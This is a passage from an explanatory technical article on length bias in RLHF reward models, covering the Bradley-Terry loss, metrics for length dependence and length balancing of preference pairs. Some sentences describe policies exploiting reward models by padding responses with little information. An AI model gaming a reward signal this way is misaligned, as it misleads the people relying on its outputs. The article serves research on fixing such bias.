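# Reward-model data augmentation and length balancing: effects on preference accuracy and length correlation

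## Reward models, preference pairs and length bias

A reward model is a language model adapted to take a prompt and a response and output a single score for how good the response is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these scores to tune other language models towards what people want. Reward models have a well-documented length bias, meaning they tend to score a longer response higher even when its content is no better. Part of this bias comes from the training data, so some developers try to reduce it by balancing the examples by length, removing some of them, or adding new ones (data augmentation).

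Some tasks don't need a learned reward model because a short program can compare a maths answer with the known solution or run code against its tests. No such program exists for judging whether an explanation is clear or a piece of advice is sensible, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason learned reward models still matter alongside rule-based rewards. For these tasks, developers collect preference pairs. Each pair consists of one prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The label may come from a paid rater, votes on a website or another language model.

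### From pairs to scores

Most reward models learn from such pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It turns the two scores into a probability that the chosen response is the better one:

P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of chosen − score of rejected))

Suppose the model gives the chosen response a score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.7. The margin is 0.5, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.62. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 0.47. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.38 and the loss 0.97. Training adjusts the model's parameters to widen the margin in favour of the chosen response. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the margin is proportional to one minus the probability, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly have a large effect on the update, while pairs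 that it already separates by a wide margin have almost none.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.7 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.7. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt. The loss also doesn't depend on why the scores differ. Any feature of the text that tends to raise the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones will lower the loss, whether it is a correct fact or forty extra words.

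Developers use the finished reward model to improve a language model, called the policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the policy to produce responses with high scores and penalises it for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, although developers can use one to label the pairs. Best-of-N selection generates N responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without training the policy. Length bias in the scores can affect the outputs of all three methods, usually by making them longer.

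### How length gets into the scores

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the length bias in reward models to labels from human raters, who favour longer outputs more than they should. In the dialogue data on which they test their models, the chosen response is the longer one in 58% of pairs.

Expert raters may also be prone to length bias. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 blinded comparisons of medical answers by more than 736 clinicians. Response length, clarity and completeness together predicted which answer clinicians chose slightly better than the clinicians' own ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did. Grouping these features weakens the evidence about length, since doctors have good reason to want clear and complete answers.

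The preference for length also has limits. In *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, both human and GPT annotators slightly favored the longer response when the difference in length was moderate, but humans slightly favored the shorter one when the difference grew too large. Some datasets are nearly balanced. In the one described in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. The imbalance varies between datasets, so anyone planning to correct it needs to measure it first.

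Even a modest length imbalance in the preference pairs can teach a reward model to favor longer responses. Suppose a toy model sees only which of two responses is longer and adds a fixed bonus to the longer one's score. If the chosen response is longer in 60% of pairs, the loss is smallest when the model gives the longer response a 0.6 probability of being preferred. This requires a bonus of about 0.41 and lowers the loss from 0.693, its value with no bonus, to 0.673. With a 50–50 split, the best bonus would be zero. A real reward model also reads the content, so the bonus shrinks where content accounts for the same choices, but some bonus remains as long as content leaves part of the imbalance unexplained.

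Length is also one of the easiest features to learn from a text, because every token adds to it regardless of content, whereas judging whether a claim is true takes knowledge. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) searched two reward models for neurons whose activity tracks length and other features of style, such as bold text and exclamation marks. They found these neurons mostly in the early layers, which is consistent with the network detecting simple cues before it has processed much of the meaning.

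In the paper's opening example, the prompt asks why leaves change colour in autumn. One response is long and well formatted but wrongly claims that trees release a special "autumn hormone"; the other is short, plain and correct. A reward model called FsfairX scores the wrong answer at −3.0312 and the right one at −3.0468. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gives the wrong answer only a 0.504 probability of being preferred, yet best-of-N selection between the two would return it every time. Because the responses differ in formatting as well as length, the example doesn't show that length alone caused the error. Across the RewardBench test set, though, FsfairX ranked 95.1% of pairs correctly when the preferred response was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. A smaller model in the same experiments showed almost no such gap (89.9% and 89.3%).

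### When length is a fair sign of quality

Longer answers are often better because they contain more information. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models that judge long texts, has more short responses among the rejected than among the chosen. The paper justifies this imbalance by arguing that detail is crucial in such tasks and that longer responses often contain more useful information. A reward model that ignored length completely would lose a useful signal unless it was good at recognising the information itself.

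*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits the quality of a response into "desirability" (whether it is correct, consistent and free of toxic language), which does not depend on length, and "information mass", which does. GPT-4 wrote answers under different instructions and judged them against its ordinary answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. Answers lengthened by repeating the same text three times, which added no information, lost to ordinary answers, as did answers that GPT-4 had filled with broad, unrelated details. This suggests that the judge was responding to information, and that length mattered because longer answers usually contain more of it. But the judge was a language model, and the study includes a case in which GPT-4 preferred the wordy answer and humans preferred the concise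 one.

Scoring shorter responses higher can also be justified. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model on harmlessness labels, and its scores fell somewhat as responses grew longer (a correlation of about −0.3). They found this unsurprising because short responses, such as refusals, are often harmless.

Length is a spurious feature when the extra words add no useful information. To test for this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model make responses wordier while keeping everything else the same. The preference models in their study chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time. In the paper's example pair, the short version says in ten words that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version makes the same points in 41 words, with phrases like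 "muscular fortification". Even this pair does not quite isolate length, because the long version also mentions jogging, cycling and thirty minutes a day, which a reader might reasonably want to know.

Pairs that differ in length but not in content are hard to write, so ordinary preference data contain few of them. In a dataset where each additional useful fact adds about twenty words and no response is padded, a reward model that gives a point per fact and one that gives a point per twenty words would produce the same margins and loss on every pair. More pairs of the same kind would not distinguish the two models. Their scores would differ only on responses with unusually few or many facts for their length, and a policy in training will eventually produce long responses with few facts.

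In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue formally that preference data determine the true reward only up to a shift for each prompt, that many reward functions explain the same data, and that a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. The shift is harmless when a model compares responses to the same prompt. Correlated features cause the damage, and length is correlated with several features, some of which people value. They argue that separating these features requires something from outside the data: an intervention on the responses, trusted labels of true quality, or an assumption about what stays constant across settings.

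*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) sets the target for length correction as no difference in reward due to length when the correctness of the answer is held fixed. Under this target, long answers can still score higher on average if they are more often correct.

### The 2023 experiments and what has changed since

Much of the work on changing preference data to weaken length bias goes back to Singhal and colleagues, who tried several such changes on three public datasets. They chose datasets that differed in task and in the source of their labels.

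| Dataset | Task | Source of the labels | Pairs | Average tokens per response | Chosen response is longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Open-ended questions with long answers | Human raters | 19.6K | 169 | 55.7% |
| Stack | Technical questions from StackExchange | Upvotes | 100K | 236 | 59.6% |
| RLCD | Dialogue over several turns | Synthetic | 40K | 45 | 63.1% |

The RLCD pairs were labeled without comparing the responses. A language model wrote both, and the prompt for the rejected one included an added instruction, for example to be unhelpful. This could plausibly make rejected responses shorter, and RLCD has the largest length imbalance of the three.

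The reward models started from Llama-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in early 2023, and trained for one or two passes over the data. Without any correction, they ranked 61.5% of held-out pairs correctly on WebGPT, 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD. Always picking the longer response would have scored 55.7% on WebGPT, only about six points below the trained model. A 13-billion-parameter model was only slightly more accurate, and Singhal and colleagues concluded that model size was not the main obstacle.

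These experiments are old, and their numbers are not a reliable guide to how current reward models behave. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models of Liu and colleagues, eight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, start from newer language models (Llama 3 and Qwen3) and train on 26 million preference pairs, over a thousand times as many as WebGPT has. Human annotators with search engines and other tools checked a small part of the data, and language models guided by those human labels helped sort the rest. In an ablation on an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million unsorted pairs did not improve a reward model over its starting point. Other designs have also appeared, including generative reward models, which write out a judgement in words. The Skywork models still use the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so changes a developer makes to the pairs still affect the scores in the way described above.

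Style also affects newer models less. The RM-Bench benchmark tests this with easy pairs, in which the better response is presented more elaborately, and hard pairs, in which the worse response is. An earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters ranked 88.9% of the easy pairs correctly but only 42.1% of the hard ones, below the 50% expected from guessing. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the new series reached 97.0% on the easy pairs and 86.5% on the hard ones. The smallest new model reached only 54.8% on the hard pairs.

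Length bias still persists, sometimes as a preference for shorter answers. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including that same 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. For each grade-school maths problem, they took a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a padded version of the correct one (477 words on average, against 171 for the concise version). In all five models, padding changed how often the correct answer outscored the wrong one, which it should not do. The oldest model favoured the padded answers, while several newer ones penalised them enough to score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The developers of the newer models had curated their data against verbosity, and Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to such efforts. This explanation is plausible, but they compared finished models rather than training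 one model with and without the curation.

The length bias they found is also smaller than in earlier work by one measure. On prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark, the correlation between length and reward among responses to the same prompt averaged 0.10 in absolute value across their five models, compared with the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because the prompts and the policies that wrote the responses differ, but it suggests that current reward models have less length bias to remove and that a correction can overshoot more easily.

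A change to the training data thus has to lower the length correlation while preserving preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. It must not lower the correlation so far that the model marks down good long answers. Either goal is trivial alone, since random scores have no length correlation but an accuracy of 50%, and an unchanged model keeps the accuracy it had. Accuracy can also be misleading because held-out pairs tend to have the same length imbalance as the training pairs. In the test set of Zhao and colleagues, for example, the chosen response is longer in 58% of pairs. Part of a model's accuracy on such a set can come from favoring longer responses, and that part may disappear when the correction works.

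## Measuring how far a reward model depends on length

The measurement that takes the least compute is length-rule agreement, the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response is longer, because it doesn't require a reward model. It equals the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer response, so a trained reward model should comfortably exceed it. In the datasets Singhal and colleagues used, it ranges from 55.7% to 63.1%. On a dataset the size of WebGPT (19.6K pairs), the standard error is about a third of a percentage point, so even a small imbalance is clearly detectable. Length should be counted in the reward model's tokens, with pairs of equal length left out or counted as half an agreement.

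The rule treats five extra tokens the same as two hundred. Two datasets can both have 60% agreement even if the chosen responses are longer by a few words in one and by whole paragraphs in the other. A histogram of the length differences (chosen minus rejected) distinguishes these cases, and balancing the data later also requires one.

Surface features other than length can also separate chosen from rejected responses. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) introduces a test set for reward models that serve individual users' preferences, and reports results for two simple classifiers trained on style features alone. Neither exceeded 65% accuracy at identifying the chosen response. The paper presents this as evidence that style doesn't reveal which response was chosen, although 65% is well above guessing. The same test on a training set would give a rough upper limit on what a reward model could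 gain from simple style cues.

### Correlating scores with length

Length-rule agreement describes the data, and a model may pick up more or less of the imbalance than the figure suggests. To find out, a developer samples several responses to each prompt, scores them, computes the Pearson correlation between length and reward within each prompt, and averages over prompts. Singhal and colleagues used eight responses per prompt. Their uncorrected reward models gave these results:

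| Dataset | Length-rule agreement | Preference accuracy | Accuracy above the length rule | Length correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 5.8 points | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 10.4 points | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 16.9 points | 0.67 |

Of the three datasets, WebGPT has the weakest length imbalance, but its reward model has the strongest correlation with length. Measuring imbalance in the data therefore can't replace measuring correlation in the model. The correlation is probably so strong because the model learned little besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that strong length bias is a symptom of reward models failing to learn clear features from most of their training pairs. Consistent with this, the WebGPT model only narrowly outperforms the length rule. This explanation is plausible, but three datasets are too few to confirm it.

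A correlation also doesn't measure how much reward each extra token adds. Suppose one model's score rises by 0.001 points per token and depends on nothing else. Its length correlation is 1, yet a hundred extra tokens add only 0.1 points. Another model adds 0.01 points per token, but its scores also vary by several points with content. Its correlation may be low although its length bonus is ten times larger. Reporting the slope next to the correlation helps, as does comparing the slope with the model's typical margin between chosen and rejected responses.

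The correlation between length and reward has to be computed within each prompt before it is averaged. Some questions call for long answers, and a Bradley-Terry model's scores are not comparable across prompts, so a correlation over all responses at once mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers. Fein and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Skywork gave lower scores to padded answers on maths problems, yet its pooled rank correlation between length and reward was +0.267 across the varied prompts of RewardBench 2. Someone relying on the pooled figure alone would probably correct this model in the wrong direction.

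With only eight responses to a prompt, the correlation for that prompt would typically land between −0.4 and 0.4 even if length and reward were unrelated. Averaging over 500 prompts reduces the standard error to about 0.02. Reward may still rise with length on some prompts and fall on others, and these effects can cancel in the average, so the spread across prompts is worth checking too, preferably with more responses per prompt. Fein and colleagues drew 64.

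The measured correlation also depends on which model generates the responses. Singhal and colleagues capped responses at 256 tokens, and the starting policy for Stack already averaged 203, close to the limit. A narrow range of lengths tends to lower a correlation, which may partly explain why Stack's is the smallest of the three. Reward models compared before and after a correction should therefore score the same responses.

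Pearson correlation also measures only the linear part of a relationship. Zhao and colleagues plotted reward against length for a 7-billion-parameter model and found that reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in places dipped slightly. If scores rose and then fell by the same amount, the correlation could be zero even though length had a strong effect. A plot of average reward in length bins of 20 or 25 tokens would show this pattern.

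None of these refinements can separate length from content, because content changes with length in natural responses. Suppose a reward model's score is

score = a × quality + b × length

and that among natural responses quality rises by d on average with each extra token. The slope of score against length is then b + a × d. As with the point-per-fact and point-per-twenty-words models earlier, a model that tracks only quality and one that tracks only length can have the same slope. The length correlation is best used as a cheap warning and as a way to compare two versions of one reward model.

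### Splitting accuracy by which response is longer

Preference labels help show whether a reward model favours longer responses. A developer can split the held-out pairs into those where the chosen response is longer and those where the rejected one is, then compute accuracy on each group. A bonus for length raises accuracy on the first group and lowers it on the second. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of models that judge answers about images, defines length bias as accuracy on the first group minus accuracy on the second. A positive gap means the judge leans towards longer answers, and a negative gap means it leans towards shorter ones.

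Overall accuracy can conceal a large change in this gap. With the 58–42 split in the test set of Zhao and colleagues, a model with 80% accuracy where the chosen response is longer and 50% where it is shorter has an overall accuracy of

0.58 × 80% + 0.42 × 50% = 67.4%

A model with 70% and 65% has

0.58 × 70% + 0.42 × 65% = 67.9%

The two look interchangeable on a leaderboard, although the gap is 30 points in one and 5 in the other.

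Real models behave similarly. Zhao and colleagues trained reward models on 30,000 dialogue pairs, starting from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, and tested them on 5,000 more. They compared an uncorrected model with three ways of correcting for length: a fixed penalty per token, a model with separate outputs for length and quality (ODIN), and their own method, FiMi-RM, which fits a curve of reward against length and trains the reward model to stop following it. The last two columns are calculated from their published figures.

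| Base model | Reward model | All pairs | Chosen longer | Rejected longer | Gap | Mean of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Uncorrected | 70.14% | 80.72% | 56.88% | 23.84 | 68.80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Length penalty | 70.45% | 79.76% | 59.01% | 20.75 | 69.39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ODIN | 70.08% | 78.61% | 59.50% | 19.11 | 69.06% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FiMi-RM | 69.75% | 73.60% | 65.70% | 7.90 | 69.65% |
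| Gemma2-9B | Uncorrected | 66.42% | 80.86% | 47.63% | 33.23 | 64.25% |
| Gemma2-9B | Length penalty | 67.31% | 79.41% | 51.81% | 27.60 | 65.61% |
| Gemma2-9B | ODIN | 67.81% | 76.81% | 56.69% | 20.12 | 66.75% |
| Gemma2-9B | FiMi-RM | 67.34% | 69.07% | 66.38% | 2.69 | 67.73% |

Overall accuracy on Qwen stays within 0.7 points across all four models, while the gap shrinks by two thirds. The uncorrected Gemma model does worse than a coin toss when the better response is the shorter one, and its overall accuracy of 66.42% gives no hint of that. (Weighting the two groups 58 to 42 gives totals about half a point above the published ones, perhaps because some pairs have equal lengths.)

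A gap of zero isn't necessarily the right target, because the two groups contain different pairs and one may be harder. For instance, if raters sometimes picked a padded answer by mistake, the labels in the first group are less reliable, and even a model that ignored length would score differently on the two groups. The gap is more informative when used to compare two models on the same pairs.

Pairs whose lengths barely differ also dilute the measure. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) used human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. They sorted the responses into five bins by length and kept only the pairs in which the preferred response was shorter by at least two bins. An older 3-billion-parameter reward model ranked 24.9% of these pairs correctly, and 49.3% after it was retrained on rewritten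 responses. That is a large reduction in length bias, but random scores would get 50%, so this result alone doesn't show that the retrained model judges content well. Accuracy on these pairs needs to be read alongside accuracy on the others.

### Counting preference flips after a rewrite

A more direct test is to change the length of a response, keep its meaning, and see whether the reward model changes its ranking. Suppose the model scores response A above response B. The tester has a language model write several versions of A and of B that convey the same content at other lengths, and scores each version of A against the original B and each version of B against the original A. A comparison counts as a flip when the ranking reverses. Kim and colleagues define the flip ratio of a pair as

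flip ratio = number of reversed comparisons / total number of comparisons

and call the pair length-biased when the ratio is above 0.5. With five versions of each response there are ten comparisons, so six reversals are enough. The test needs no human labels because it compares the model's ranking with its own earlier ranking.

They applied it to 49,861 pairs with a 3-billion-parameter reference model and flagged 23,651 of them (47.43%). This is not the rate to expect in ordinary data, because they had selected pairs in which the preferred response was longer and fell into a different length bin, where length bias is most likely to matter.

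The test's accuracy depends on how well the rewrites hold quality constant. Under the earlier formula, a rewrite that adds n tokens and changes quality by q changes the score by a × q + b × n. If q = 0, any change in score comes from length. If the longer version also gains a useful example, a model with no length bias (b = 0) will rightly score it higher, and the test may count that as a length-driven flip. If the rewrite is awkward, the loss of quality can cancel the bonus for length and hide a real bias.

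Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite responses, with edits such as inserting filler, repeating or pruning sentences, paraphrasing and changing the format. A classifier then checked whether each rewrite preserved the original meaning, and about 473,000 of 474,000 passed. Either the rewrites were excellent or the classifier was lenient, and reading a random sample by hand would show which. Reward models also respond to lists and headings, so the format changes may have caused some of the flips.

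Some flips have nothing to do with length, since almost any rewording could reverse the order if A leads B by only 0.01 points. A control set of paraphrases with about the same length as the originals would show how often this happens, and only flips above that rate count as evidence of length bias. A model that favours length should also flip more often when its preferred response gets shorter than when it gets longer. *Personalized RewardBench* includes a related control, in which paraphrasing the responses changed the average accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points, within the margin of error. However, individual rankings can reverse in both directions and leave the average unchanged, so this result doesn't show how often they flipped.

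A language model asked to lengthen a human answer may also correct its spelling and smooth its style. To control for this, Bharadwaj and colleagues had the model write a wordy version and then rewrite that version to be plain again. They compared the two rewrites and left out the original text. Because the same model rewrote both, these incidental changes should largely cancel out.

They also asked people which version they preferred, collecting three votes on each of 100 pairs for length and for each of four other features. These votes provide a human baseline, which the flip ratio lacks. If people also prefer the longer version in some pairs, the rewrite has probably added something of value, and a reward model that agrees with them isn't making a mistake. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore report both how often the model picks the wordier version and how often it disagrees with the human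 majority, which they call miscalibration. The sample is small, so a rate of 60% on 100 pairs has a standard error of about five points.

The check is easier in maths because a program can confirm that a padded solution still reaches the right answer, as in the test by Fein and colleagues. They acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended writing, where length bias probably matters most.

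### When a loss of accuracy is real

Preference accuracy often drops by a few points after a correction for length, but part of the drop may be an artefact of the test set. Suppose a model can judge 40% of the pairs correctly from content and picks the longer response in the remaining 60%. If the longer response is the chosen one in 58% of those remaining pairs, the model's accuracy is 40% + 0.6 × 58% = 74.8%. If a correction then removes the preference for length but leaves the content judgement unchanged, the model guesses at random on those pairs, and its accuracy falls by 4.8 points to 40% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%.

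*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* gives an example of a related shortcut, preferring whichever answer seems more informative. The answer that seemed more informative was wrong in 32% of the original test pairs, and the judges scored above 65%. When the researchers removed pairs until that answer was wrong half the time, the same judges did only slightly better than guessing.

Zhao and colleagues defend FiMi-RM by arguing that a model that ranked purely by length would get every pair right in the larger group, where the chosen response is longer, so lower accuracy there means that the model has stopped relying on length. Their figures fit this account. On Qwen, accuracy fell by 7.1 points in that group and rose by 8.8 where the chosen response was shorter. On Gemma, it fell by 11.8 and rose by 18.8. The mean of the two groups, which is the accuracy on an evenly split test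 set, rose by 0.9 points on Qwen and 3.5 on Gemma. The 0.4-point overall loss on Qwen is smaller than the standard error for a test set of 5,000 pairs, about 0.65 points.

But the argument could excuse almost any loss of accuracy in the larger group, because a model that had become worse at judging content would lose accuracy there too. Pairs of nearly equal length are best for telling the two explanations apart. Length can't help on them, so if accuracy falls there by more than the sampling error, the correction has damaged the model's judgement of content. The smaller group provides a second check, because a model that has only dropped a shortcut should improve on pairs where the shortcut favoured the wrong response. If it doesn't, something else has gone wrong.

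Many test sets have few pairs of equal length, but a regression can estimate the accuracy from all the pairs. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), a study of social bias in reward models, uses a logistic regression of this form:

log-odds of a correct ranking = β₀ + β₁ × length difference

Here the difference is the length of the correct response minus that of the incorrect one. When the lengths are equal, the second term is zero and the estimated accuracy is 1 / (1 + e^−β₀). On a set of moral judgements, every model in the study preferred the longer candidate, with β₁ between 0.07 and 0.14 per token. At 0.1, ten extra tokens in the correct response multiply the odds that the model prefers it by about 2.7. Accuracy at equal length was still within three points of the raw accuracy, so a clear length preference needn't inflate accuracy much, and the regression can be used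 to check whether it has. The regression assumes that each token shifts the log-odds by the same amount, which is doubtful for long responses given the curve that Zhao and colleagues found.

A correction can pass these checks and still reduce accuracy on prompts that call for a long answer. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Bu and colleagues (2025) in which length balancing and a two-output model both lowered the length correlation but also lowered overall accuracy. Both methods more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response because the task called for one. This is a real loss, although it falls within the group where Zhao and colleagues would expect a harmless one. To tell real losses from harmless ones, a developer can set aside prompts that explicitly ask for detail, or for which several raters agree that a full answer is better, and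 report accuracy on them separately. Zhao and colleagues note that some users ask for long answers and that the true correlation between length and human preference may not be zero.

### Benchmarks that control for style

Matched pairs are laborious to build from scratch, but the public benchmark *RM-Bench* (2024) already contains some. For each prompt, it supplies a correct and an incorrect response, each in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. It has about 1,330 prompts, according to *AdaJudge* (2026), which uses it to test a new reward-model design. Comparing the score of every correct version with that of every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Three are the easy pairs described earlier, three are the hard pairs, and three have matching styles and make up the Normal score. At the benchmark's release,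 even the best of nearly 40 reward models struggled to beat guessing when style favoured the wrong answer.

The difference between the Easy and Hard scores works like the gap in split accuracy, but has the advantage of using the same answers on both sides. The Normal score is the matched-style check. The Hard score, however, mixes length with formatting. One of its three comparisons pairs a concise correct answer with a detailed plain-text incorrect one, another changes only the Markdown, and the third changes both. Measuring the effect of length alone requires two figures that the headline scores don't include, the accuracy when the correct answer is concise and the incorrect one is detailed plain text, and the accuracy with those styles swapped.

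In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) retrained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma reward model after reweighting its preference pairs. Averaged over five training runs, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, from 42.4% to 56.6%, and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. The Normal score fell by 1.5 points with a standard error of 0.4, which suggests that the model became slightly but measurably worse at judging content when style doesn't favor either response.

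These gains are weaker evidence than they look, because Wang and colleagues chose the weights to raise Hard accuracy and lower Easy accuracy on RM-Bench. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check because they kept it for validation, and accuracy there fell by 1.4 points. A second set of weights, with separate targets for each subject area, raised overall RM-Bench accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy by 4.3 points. These drops are a reason to test a correction for lost accuracy on a benchmark that wasn't used to tune it.

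## Balancing the training pairs by length

Length balancing removes or reweights preference pairs until the chosen response is longer than the rejected one as often as it is shorter, and by as much. It needs no new text, labels or loss function, so it is one of the easiest corrections to try. However, each pair also carries information about content, which is lost when the pair is dropped.

### Matching bins of length difference

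Singhal and colleagues balanced WebGPT, Stack and RLCD as follows:

1. For each pair, subtract the length of the rejected response from the length of the chosen one, in tokens.
2. Sort the pairs into bins of 10 tokens.
3. Match each bin with its mirror image. For example, pairs whose chosen response is about 20 tokens longer go with pairs whose chosen response is about 20 tokens shorter.
4. Subsample the fuller bin until the two contain the same number of pairs.

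Suppose one bin holds 300 pairs in which the chosen response is longer, and the bin for the opposite length difference holds 200 in which it is shorter. The procedure drops 100 of the 300 and keeps 400 of the 500 pairs. It would be simpler to equalise only the total numbers of pairs with longer and shorter chosen responses, but this could balance pairs whose chosen response is 200 tokens longer with pairs whose chosen response is 5 tokens shorter.

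Length-rule agreement puts a ceiling on how much data can survive. Ignoring ties, every remaining pair with a longer chosen response needs a partner with a shorter one, so

surviving share ≤ 2 × (1 − agreement)

Balancing can keep at most 89% of the pairs in WebGPT, 81% in Stack and 74% in RLCD, which loses more than 10,000 of its 40,000 pairs. It keeps fewer if the shorter response is preferred more often in some length-difference bins. For example, if the longer response is preferred in 600 of 1,000 pairs, balancing can keep at most 800. But if the pairs with small length differences include 200 where the longer response is preferred and 250 where the shorter one is, balancing keeps 400 of them. The pairs with large differences then split 400 to 150 in favor of the longer response, and balancing keeps 300, for a total of 700.

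### What happened to accuracy

Balancing cost accuracy on all three datasets, and it lowered the length correlation substantially on two of them.

| Dataset | Accuracy after balancing | Change in accuracy | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 52.6% | −8.9 points | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 61.9% | −8.1 points | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 73.1% | −6.9 points | 0.67 | 0.62 |

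The WebGPT result is close to a failure. With about 1,600 test pairs, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so the accuracy of 52.6% is only about two standard errors above guessing, and nearly random scores would have a length correlation near zero anyway. On RLCD, the model lost accuracy and kept almost all of its length correlation. Stack was the only dataset where the correlation nearly vanished while accuracy stayed well above 50%.

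The balanced models may have lost accuracy because they had fewer pairs to learn from. A model trained on a random subset of the same size would test this, but Singhal and colleagues report no such model. They report that one pass over 10,000 pairs takes about two GPU-hours, so this control would have needed little compute on WebGPT. They did train other models on about half of each dataset, keeping pairs on which an earlier model had low confidence. These models scored 58.8% on WebGPT and 77.2% on RLCD, several points higher than the balanced models, but only 59.5% on Stack. Because the pairs were not chosen at random, these results are a poor substitute for the control.

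Newer evidence also suggests that a modest cut in data does little harm. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train policies on 63,452 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with GPT-4 ratings, and trained others on a random 30% of those pairs. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, the win rate of a Llama-3.1-8B policy was 15.2% with all the data and 14.7% with the random subset. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 9.3% and 9.4%. These results are for policies rather than reward models, and the dataset contained conflicting labels by design. Still, a smaller dataset alone seems unlikely to explain a loss of seven to nine points, unless balancing removed far more pairs than the ceiling requires.

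Another explanation is the lost shortcut described earlier, in which a model stops benefiting from a length-biased test set. A rough calculation shows how much this could account for. Assume the uncorrected model judges a share s of the test pairs correctly from content and applies the length rule to the rest. On WebGPT,

s + (1 − s) × 55.7% = 61.5%

so s is about 13%. If balancing turns the length rule into guessing and changes nothing else, accuracy should fall to 13.1% + 86.9% × 50% = 56.5%. The same calculation for all three datasets gives:

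| Dataset | Accuracy expected from losing the shortcut | Accuracy after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 56.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack | 62.9% | 61.9% |
| RLCD | 72.9% | 73.1% |

The calculation assumes that the test pairs are as imbalanced as the whole dataset and that length is equally informative whether or not the model can judge the content. On Stack, losing length as a shortcut would explain seven of the eight points. On WebGPT, it would leave about four points unexplained, which is roughly three standard errors. The close match on RLCD is probably a coincidence, because a model that had stopped using length would be unlikely to have a length correlation of 0.62.

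The labels may also have offered the model little to learn apart from length. Singhal and colleagues tracked the score margin of each training pair over several passes through the data and found that most margins stayed near zero. If the models learned so little from most pairs, balancing WebGPT by length removed the one pattern its model could learn easily. Stack doesn't fit this explanation, because its balanced model still reached 61.9% accuracy.

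Two measurements would help separate these explanations. If a model trained on a random subset of the same size loses as much accuracy, the cause is the amount of data. If the loss shrinks on a test set balanced like the training set, the cause is the length shortcut. If neither happens, balancing made the model worse at judging content, or the model was never good at it.

### When balancing overcorrects

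Balancing can also teach a model to mark down length. Suppose the raters' choices in one bin follow

log-odds that the longer response is chosen = content advantage + b

where the content advantage is how much better the longer response really is, and b is the raters' bias towards length. If the bin has 300 pairs with the longer response chosen and 200 with the shorter one chosen, balancing keeps two thirds of the 300. That multiplies the odds by 2/3 at every level of content advantage, which is the same as adding ln(2/3), or −0.41. In the balanced data,

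log-odds that the longer response is chosen = content advantage + b − 0.41

If content favors neither the longer nor the shorter response, the whole imbalance comes from length bias, b is 0.41, and balancing removes the bias. If the raters have no length bias and the longer response won more often only because it was more often better, b is zero, and balancing adds a length penalty that the raters never applied. A model that fits the balanced data well will then give the longer of two equally good responses only a 40% probability of being preferred.

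The length correlation won't reveal this error. Longer responses in this example still tend to have better content, which raises their scores, but the new penalty lowers them, so the two effects can cancel and leave a correlation near zero. Detecting the penalty requires rewritten or matched pairs. The calculation also gives a reason not to balance a dataset all the way to 50–50 when part of its imbalance comes from better content. Such a penalty could help explain why balancing in Bu and colleagues' experiments led to more failures on prompts that called for a long answer.

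### Why the correlation can survive balancing

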